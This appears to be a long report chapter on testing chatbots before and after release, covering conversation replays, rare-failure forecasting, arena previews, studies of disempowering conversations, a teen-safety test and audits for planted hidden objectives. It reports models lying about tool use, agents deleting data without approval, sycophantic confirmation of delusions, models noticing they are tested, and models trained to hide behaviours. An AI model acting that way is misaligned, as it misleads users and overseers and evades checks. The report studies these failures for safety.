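The summer's incidents cannot fully explain the shelving either, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after all of them. Jain's reason for treating the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, differently was that it had got worse in two respects. The flattering update had also been worse than the version before it, but in 2025 OpenAI had no launch test that would show this. Most likely, the 2025 failure helped establish that a decline in behaviour could stop a launch, and the 2026 incidents made OpenAI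 much less willing to overlook this one. OpenAI's launch criteria from before June 2026 would help show which mattered more. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed those too, the 2025 failure had more influence on the decision.

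## Pre-release tests built from real use, 2025 to 2026

Many of the failures from 2023 to 2025 came to light when members of the public asked their own questions. Developers have since looked for ways to get such questions before launch, while they can still hold back a faulty model. OpenAI replays old conversations with the new model. Anthropic researchers and their colleagues have worked out how to forecast rare failures from a small sample. Developers can also put unreleased models on websites where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them.

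### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI researchers described tests built from real ChatGPT traffic in December 2025, under the name production evaluations. In June 2026 Williams and colleagues published a fuller version, which they call deployment simulation. It works as follows:

1. Software removes account details and other identifying information from recent conversations with an existing model.
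2. Staff draw a random sample of users' messages, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
5. Another language model, the grader, checks each reply against written descriptions of known faults, which gives a rate for each fault.
6. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, so staff can compare the forecast with the result.

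The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. OpenAI included only users who let it use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Some of the most sensitive conversations are therefore probably missing.

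The team made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the results. It registered a first set before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The published figures come from the second set. They show that the method can forecast unseen results, but because that set was registered after the release, they don't show that OpenAI had these forecasts when it decided to launch.

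Some forecasts were very close and others were badly wrong. These are the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
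| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) reports that the median forecast across all the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. It also compares the simulation with OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts. Where the real rate of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. On average, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2, and that assumption gave a closer estimate for 9 of the 20 behaviours. But where behaviour had changed substantially, the simulation gave the closer estimate in 8 of 11 cases.

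Emotional reliance and delusional beliefs are the behaviours in the table most similar to the flattery in the April 2025 ChatGPT update. The simulation predicted that both would become slightly less common, but their real rates rose. This may be because the simulation generates only one reply, whereas dependence can build up over many. However, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments that simulated several turns.

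The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any large difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. Most of the worst errors came from the simulation, and without its effect the largest would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since fixed the mismatch it suspects was mainly responsible.

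Calculator hacking is also the only previously unknown fault the method has found. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit found it in a simulation of that release. But the team ran the simulation after the release, so the result shows only that the audit could have warned OpenAI. The fault was also fairly common, and a rarer one would have been harder to find.

### Whether models recognise the replay

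GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all traditional tests but classed only 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. This removes much of the worry that a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

The evidence is less reassuring for coding agents. These agents open files and run commands, which would be dangerous on live systems, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the results with help from a copy of the original files. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 9.6% of the runs, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested, compared with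 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

Astra's count could therefore be lower partly because it behaves better when observed. To check, OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

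### Public conversations for outside testers

Researchers without access to OpenAI's records can replay public conversations instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Replaying these conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although they were recorded before the model's release. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average forecast from WildChat was wrong by a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic.

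WildChat works much less well for faults involving tools and long tasks, where Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than for other faults. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages. A tester who relied on this sample would have few chances to see a chatbot go wrong after an hour of argument, as Bing Chat did.

### Forecasting the worst query

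OpenAI estimates that replaying conversations cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Jones and colleagues try to forecast such rare failures without observing any. They measure how close each test query came to producing a bad answer, whereas an ordinary test records only whether it did. They then use the riskiest queries to predict how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

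Let m be the number of test queries, n the larger number expected after release, and pᵢ the elicitation probability of query i. The forecast has five steps:

1. Estimate pᵢ for each of the m queries. Testers can sample many responses and count the bad ones, or calculate the probability of one particular bad response directly from the model, which is much cheaper.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψᵢ = −ln(−ln pᵢ). A higher probability gives a higher score.
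3. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b to the ten highest scores. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach each higher score, and b is the line's intercept.
4. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives −ln n = aQ(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert this score back into a probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))). This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

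The straight line is an assumption, but it has a basis in statistics. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is almost straight when plotted this way.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1% and the tenth riskiest 0.1%. For simplicity, the line here goes through only these two points instead of being fitted to all ten. Their scores are −1.53 and −1.93, and their values of ln S are ln(1/1,000) = −6.91 and ln(10/1,000) = −4.61. The line through them has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −15.58. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51, so Q(n) = −(11.51 − 15.58)/(−5.68) ≈ −0.72, which converts to a probability of about 13%.

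| Number of queries | Score exceeded by one query in that number | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% | Forecast |

If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, it would probably have seen no failures. But the forecast is that the riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour about one time in eight.

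Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 queries. In tests of whether models would give out dangerous information, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the remaining 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. This happened 34% of the time with their method and 72% of the time with a simpler one that fitted a curve to all the queries.

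The team also tested ordinary instructions rather than attacks. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then measured how likely each was to make a model choose a harmful option, such as gaining power, in a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Developers most need the forecast when no prompt in the test set has pushed that probability above 50%, and in those cases the error rose to 14 points.

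These results depend on only ten queries, so one unusual query can shift the whole line. The first step also requires many responses, because a behaviour with a probability of 0.1% will usually not appear in a hundred responses to a query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer responses, called importance sampling. Researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version is 50 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one-fiftieth.

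### Previews on LMArena and the Llama 4 dispute

Visitors to LMArena, the site behind Chatbot Arena, enter a prompt, see two answers, and choose the one they prefer. They don't know which models they are comparing, so a company's reputation can't influence their choice. This lets a developer learn before launch whether strangers like a new model. The developer may also discover that the model refuses harmless requests or writes in an irritating style.

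LMArena turns the votes into scores using the Elo system from chess. A model that leads another by d points should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64%. Small changes in style can shift these scores a lot. If two models are equally good but one wins 60% of the votes because it is chattier, it leads by about 70 points.

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick (quoted by Willison), second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed that the released model did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers people had voted for.

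LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, including the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental version consistently gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies and tested the released version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AiNews reports.

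In Meta's defence, LMArena did not forbid customised models, and Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. An executive also denied that the company had manipulated its test scores, according to Neowin. But Meta did not say that the score belonged to a different model from the one people could download. Whatever Meta intended, the votes were poor evidence about the released model, which might not have had the faults that voters found in the preview.

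Even when the previewed model is identical to the released one, the votes mainly measure first impressions. Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* compares them to a taste test with a single sip, much as Kelsey Piper compared the flattering ChatGPT update to New Coke. That update did well in OpenAI's A/B test and could have done just as well in a preview. The published prompts and answers are more useful than the score for finding faults, because outsiders can judge them for themselves.

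### What replays, forecasts and previews miss

The flattering update is nonetheless the kind of failure that replaying conversations should catch best. OpenAI could have run the same users' messages through the old and new versions, but the graders would have needed instructions to look for sycophancy, which is not one of the 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues track. Their category for delusional beliefs would probably have covered ChatGPT's reply to the person who heard radio signals through the walls, but none of the 20 covers its praise for a soggy cereal cafe. OpenAI now tests for sycophancy separately, which helps catch that fault but not faults that nobody has described yet.

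The automated audit is meant to fill this gap, but OpenAI used it only to look for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user. A historically absurd picture or a political lean might not count as misaligned behaviour. Members of the public aren't limited to one category of fault, and they often recognise a fault because of something they happen to know, as the astronomers did with Bard.

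Old conversations also cannot contain requests that only a new product makes possible. Before Gemini could draw people, nobody could have asked it for a picture of a Founding Father. Jones and colleagues' forecasts have the same limitation, because they assume future queries will resemble the test queries and differ only in number. Visitors to a comparison site write new prompts, and volunteers in a trial like OpenAI's alpha phase can use the real app, but neither group is likely to try everything the public will. No test before release would have caught the instruction someone added to Grok's system prompt in May 2025, months after launch.

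Replays have two advantages over public probing. Staff know how many replies they checked, so they can calculate a failure rate, which they couldn't do from a collection of screenshots. Also, no user receives the bad answers that a replay produces. When the public found a chatbot encouraging someone to stop taking medication, people were already using it.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after launch. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among real queries and estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. The sample would then include new uses as they appear, but the developer would still have to choose in advance which behaviour to measure.

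## Failures that public probing cannot reveal

Members of the public can find faults without deciding in advance what to look for, but somebody has to notice a fault before it can be posted. Most of the failures that became news between 2023 and 2026 were easy to recognise without training, such as an answer about baseball that turned to South African politics. Other failures look like good answers, happen to people who would rather keep quiet, or can't be seen in any single conversation. Some occur in models that the public never gets to use.

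### A simple model of public reports

The number of reports that a fault produces depends on four quantities:

expected reports = conversations × failure rate × chance that the user recognises the failure × chance that the user then posts it

The table applies this to two faults in a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. All the figures are invented.

| | Obvious fault | Fault that looks like a good answer |
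|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Failures per day | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that the user recognises it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| Failures recognised per day | 100 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the user then posts it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected reports | 1 per day | 1 in 1,000 days |

The second fault is a thousand times as common as the first but produces a thousandth as many reports. On average, it will affect a billion conversations before anyone reports it, and the chance that anyone reports it during the first year is about 31%.

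A huge number of users can expose failures that happen rarely, but it helps much less with failures that hardly anyone recognises. The model simplifies by giving every user the same chance of recognising a failure, whereas one determined checker like Dmitri Brereton can find what thousands of viewers overlooked. It also assumes that every report has an effect, but nobody seems to have acted on the Indian user's complaint about Sidney in November 2022.

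### Failures that please the user

Users in OpenAI's A/B test liked the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, and it became a scandal largely because its praise was so crude. More convincing flattery might never have reached social media. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something more serious than flattery in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often conversations had "disempowerment potential", meaning that they could lead someone to believe something false, adopt the chatbot's moral judgements in place of their own, or act against their own values.

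No researcher read the conversations. One Claude model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three scales. Software then grouped descriptions of similar conversations and summarised each group. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the severe rates as simple fractions:

| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Rate |
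|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day. In some conversations of this kind, people described being watched by relatives or intelligence services, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over dozens of exchanges. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

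The exact rates are uncertain. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "severe" rating meets it even if the human chose "moderate". The rates also measure potential for harm, not actual harm. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as underestimates, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice seldom return to the same conversation to say so.

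For public probing, users' ratings matter more than the rates. The team took a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's moral judgements or sent messages it had drafted. Some who had sent such messages wrote things like "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated their conversations above average.

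These ratings are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Each one covers a whole conversation, so the user may have been rewarding a useful paragraph elsewhere in it, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more sceptical answer. Still, people who believe what a chatbot has told them have no reason to report it as a fault, so the third quantity in the model is close to zero for them as long as the belief lasts.

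Training may not remove the problem either. The team tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like and can serve as a reward signal in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick among them. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random.

Finding failures that users like requires examining conversations without relying on users' opinions of them. Normally only developers can do this, but in a trial in spring 2026, Anthropic gave three outside groups a form of this access (Anthropic, 2026). Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. A researcher wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and the researcher saw only the resulting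 categories and their percentages. Anthropic could not veto findings for being inconvenient, but it could review them for accuracy and for anything that might compromise privacy, help with misuse or reveal confidential information, which could be a broad category.

A badly worded question puts conversations in the wrong category, and the method's privacy protection makes this hard to fix because nobody can open the conversations to check. The outside teams practised on WildChat, the public collection of older conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories when applied to Claude's users. None of the three groups set out to count delusions or harmful advice, though the trial shows that outsiders could.

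### Failures that stay private

Some people know that a chatbot has treated them badly but won't post the conversation because it contains the worst moments of their lives. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives weekly estimates, shown in the table, that indicate how many such conversations there may be. The Australian Psychological Society converted the first two estimates into numbers of people using a total of 800 million weekly users, and the third number is based on the same total.

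| Possible signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| A mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. They also measure only how many people were in difficulty, and OpenAI did not publish how many of them ChatGPT had failed. If it had given a harmful answer to one in a hundred people in the second group, a rate made up for illustration, that would be 12,000 people a week.

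OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change these estimates a lot, because the conversations are so rare. Suppose that 70 out of 100,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them will flag 63. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, that adds about 100. The total of about 163 is more than twice the true number, and most of the people flagged show no such signs.

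Even when somebody does share such a conversation, readers may disagree about whether the chatbot did anything wrong. This is much harder to agree on than whether a picture of a Founding Father is wrong. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge more than 1,800 responses to people in serious distress, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Lawsuits have made a few private conversations public. In August 2025, parents sued OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide, alleging that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. Other lawsuits over private conversations followed. A family may have access to the user's account, and a court can order a company to hand over its records, so a lawsuit can establish in detail what a chatbot wrote to one person, but not how often the same thing happens. It also requires a harm grave enough to sue over and a relative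 who finds the conversation.

Measuring these failures requires access to company records, with strong protection for the people in them. Tests on recorded conversations can supply some of the figures, though they may leave out the most sensitive chats. Testers without records can write messages from invented people in crisis, which at least shows how the chatbot would answer.

### Failures that appear only in aggregate

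Suppose a chatbot that comments on job applications gives a favourable answer to 60% of applicants from one group and 55% from another, although the applications are equally good. Each applicant sees only one answer, which will probably look reasonable. Nobody in the second group can tell whether a different name would have produced a better answer.

Testers who want to detect this gap first have to decide how often they are willing to be wrong. A common choice is a 5% chance of reporting a gap that doesn't exist (the significance level) and an 80% chance of finding one that does (the power). The number of cases needed in each group is then roughly

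n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that match those two choices. With rates of 0.60 and 0.55, the bracket comes to 0.24 + 0.2475 = 0.4875, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The result is about 1,530 cases in each group, or 3,060 in all. A gap between 60% and 40% would need only about 94 in each. The size of the gap is squared in the formula, so a bias a quarter as large takes roughly sixteen times as much testing.

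Even 3,060 screenshots from users would not show whether a chatbot treats applicants differently by group, because people post a biased selection and the applications would also differ in quality. A tester has to write the applications, change only the detail that identifies the group, and count every answer. Outsiders can do this through an API without the company's help, so they can find failures of this kind if they organise a proper test. The Princeton study of ChatGPT's election answers used a similar method, although it also needed volunteers' real accounts.

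### A structured test of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features that ChatGPT switches on for users it estimates to be between 13 and 17. Before testing the new mode, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media published the questions it wanted answered. It had already run a large set of prompts on teenagers' ChatGPT accounts in July and early August so that it could repeat them after the launch and compare the results. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after.

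The mental health part had 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. Testers then recorded what each answer contained:

| Content of the answer | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
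| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Hotlines appeared in about 20 fewer answers out of 201. If the two rounds are treated as independent samples, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. Some topics changed much more than the average. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and rose from 4% to 58% on substance use.

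A teenager who asked about depression in September could not have noticed any of this. Clinical reviewers thought much of what ChatGPT wrote was sound, and an answer that kindly suggests talking to a parent doesn't look like a failure. The missing hotline becomes a fault only when someone decides that answers should include one and measures how often they leave it out.

The figures don't clearly show that the new mode made ChatGPT worse. The fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance, and answers mentioned trusted adults more often. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not explain the difference. Common Sense Media acknowledges this, and that it did not measure how consistently its testers scored the answers. It still rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, because ChatGPT missed the group's 95% threshold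 for crisis referrals on three of the five most serious kinds of harm.

A second test examined the alerts OpenAI promises to send parents when a teenager's conversations suggest serious danger. Public probing is particularly bad at finding such faults, because parents can't notice a missing alert unless they already know about the conversation. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. They posed as four invented teenagers and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between five minutes and an hour. They received no alerts for these accounts, though they received four in weeks of testing on other accounts.

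Common Sense Media concluded that the alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI, which reviewed a draft, replied that the two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and then added this requirement to its help pages. Some test accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer. The longer-linked accounts are still evidence against OpenAI, but Common Sense Media did not publish how many there were. Its explanation about account history is plausible but untested. Testers could check it by linking a new account and an old one for the same number of hours and sending both the same messages.

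Deep in a conversation in which an invented teenager had gone four days without sleep and was hearing voices, ChatGPT asked the testers which of two answers they preferred. This matters for how developers collect ratings, because a real person in that state might well prefer the answer that agrees with the voices.

Unlike public probing, this kind of test needs money, experts and a baseline from before the change. It also covers only what its designers thought of. Users' complaints can suggest what to test, but they tend to be about faults that are obvious in a single exchange. In an earlier assessment with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, Common Sense Media (2025) found that leading chatbots had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions common among young people.

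### Behaviour that a model conceals

A model can also have a tendency that it denies when asked and shows only in certain situations. Researchers study this by planting such a tendency in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three found the objective. The teams had different kinds of access to the model, but four teams are too few to show which kind matters most.

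In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with an AI agent instead of the human teams. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of the open model Llama 3.3, including excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Half the copies learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others. Using all four combinations of methods for each behaviour gave 56 models.

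The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with a model and write its system prompt. In each set of runs it also had one additional tool. It investigated for a fixed length of time, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It tried each model 16 times with each tool. These are some of the results:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
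| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of tests run by another automated tester | 30.9% |
| A helper that writes many openings for the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| A helper that gets the model to write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that has the model continue many plain texts, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

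The three best tools all bypass the way a model normally responds as a chatbot. A model trained not to disclose something in its answers may still disclose it when it continues a document or writes the user's next message. Access to a model's internals raised the success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against disclosure, and made little difference on models trained on conversations.

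Success also depended on the behaviour and how the researchers had planted it. Chat alone reliably found flattery, because the models flattered in ordinary answers, but it found excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64 runs. Adding the other tester's summaries raised this to 41, although the summaries lowered the success rate overall. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations, its advantage was modest and largely vanished after the stronger training against confessing. A developer that trained on conversations and wanted to hide something would be hard to catch with any of these tools.

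The 35.5% figure is not an estimate of the public's chance of finding a concealed behaviour. Unlike ordinary users, the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. But millions of users make far more attempts than one small agent, and some are cleverer. The planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident in training.

To look for concealed behaviour in a commercial chatbot, auditors would need to control the raw text the model receives, which consumer apps don't allow. Access to the weights would let them use the other tools, and training data might show where a behaviour came from. Anyone can already do most of this with an open model, but the developer has to agree to it for ChatGPT or Claude.

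### Dangerous abilities and unreleased models

Some tests need specialists, unusual equipment and a version of the model that the public can't get. The UK's AI Security Institute used all three in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), in which two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. Ordinary users who tried to repeat this would first have to get past the safeguards. They would then need a realistic network to attack, and attacking a real one is a crime. A refusal in the app therefore doesn't show the public what the model could do if the safeguards failed. To find that out, appointed testers need an agreement with the developer that gives them an unrestricted version.

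The public can't test an unreleased model, though the company may already be using it internally. Outsiders learned about the faults of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only through the press, and Hugging Face encountered OpenAI's agents when the agents harmed it. Audits that cover models in internal use, as Brundage and colleagues propose, could find such faults earlier. A legal duty to report serious incidents could also reveal them earlier, if staff recognise an incident when it happens.

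### Whether such failures come out anyway

Most of what public probing misses may eventually become known, as former employees talk, families sue, and researchers go back to old data. Some chatbot cases support this. A former OpenAI researcher revealed Microsoft's early GPT-4 test in India, and interviews with staff gave a fuller account of testers' doubts about the flattering update. The rates of delusional conversations and of users in crisis are also public, because the companies chose to publish them.

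But this information often takes a long time to reach the public. Microsoft confirmed the Indian test only in 2024, long after the chatbot's wider release. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with disempowerment potential became more common in the data they examined from late 2024 to late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, but the public didn't learn of this until January 2026.

Evidence may also be deleted before researchers look for it. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited period, so the team had to measure that trend in user-rated conversations, which the company keeps longer. They could not tell whether Claude had changed, different people had begun to leave ratings, or the same people had become more willing to discuss their troubles. A random sample saved each month would have ruled out at least the second explanation.

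Each route to disclosure also depends on someone knowing there is something to disclose. The reply is therefore strongest for grave private harms, where a family has lost someone, and for decisions that employees argued over at the time. It is much weaker for a concealed tendency that the developer hasn't discovered either, since no employee can leak it. No one can say what share of hidden failures eventually comes out, because those that never do cannot be counted.

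The biased comments on job applications would be among the failures least likely to be discovered. No applicant has seen enough answers to suspect bias, and the company's staff may never have compared the two groups. A lawyer or researcher who did suspect bias would still have to run the 3,060 cases.
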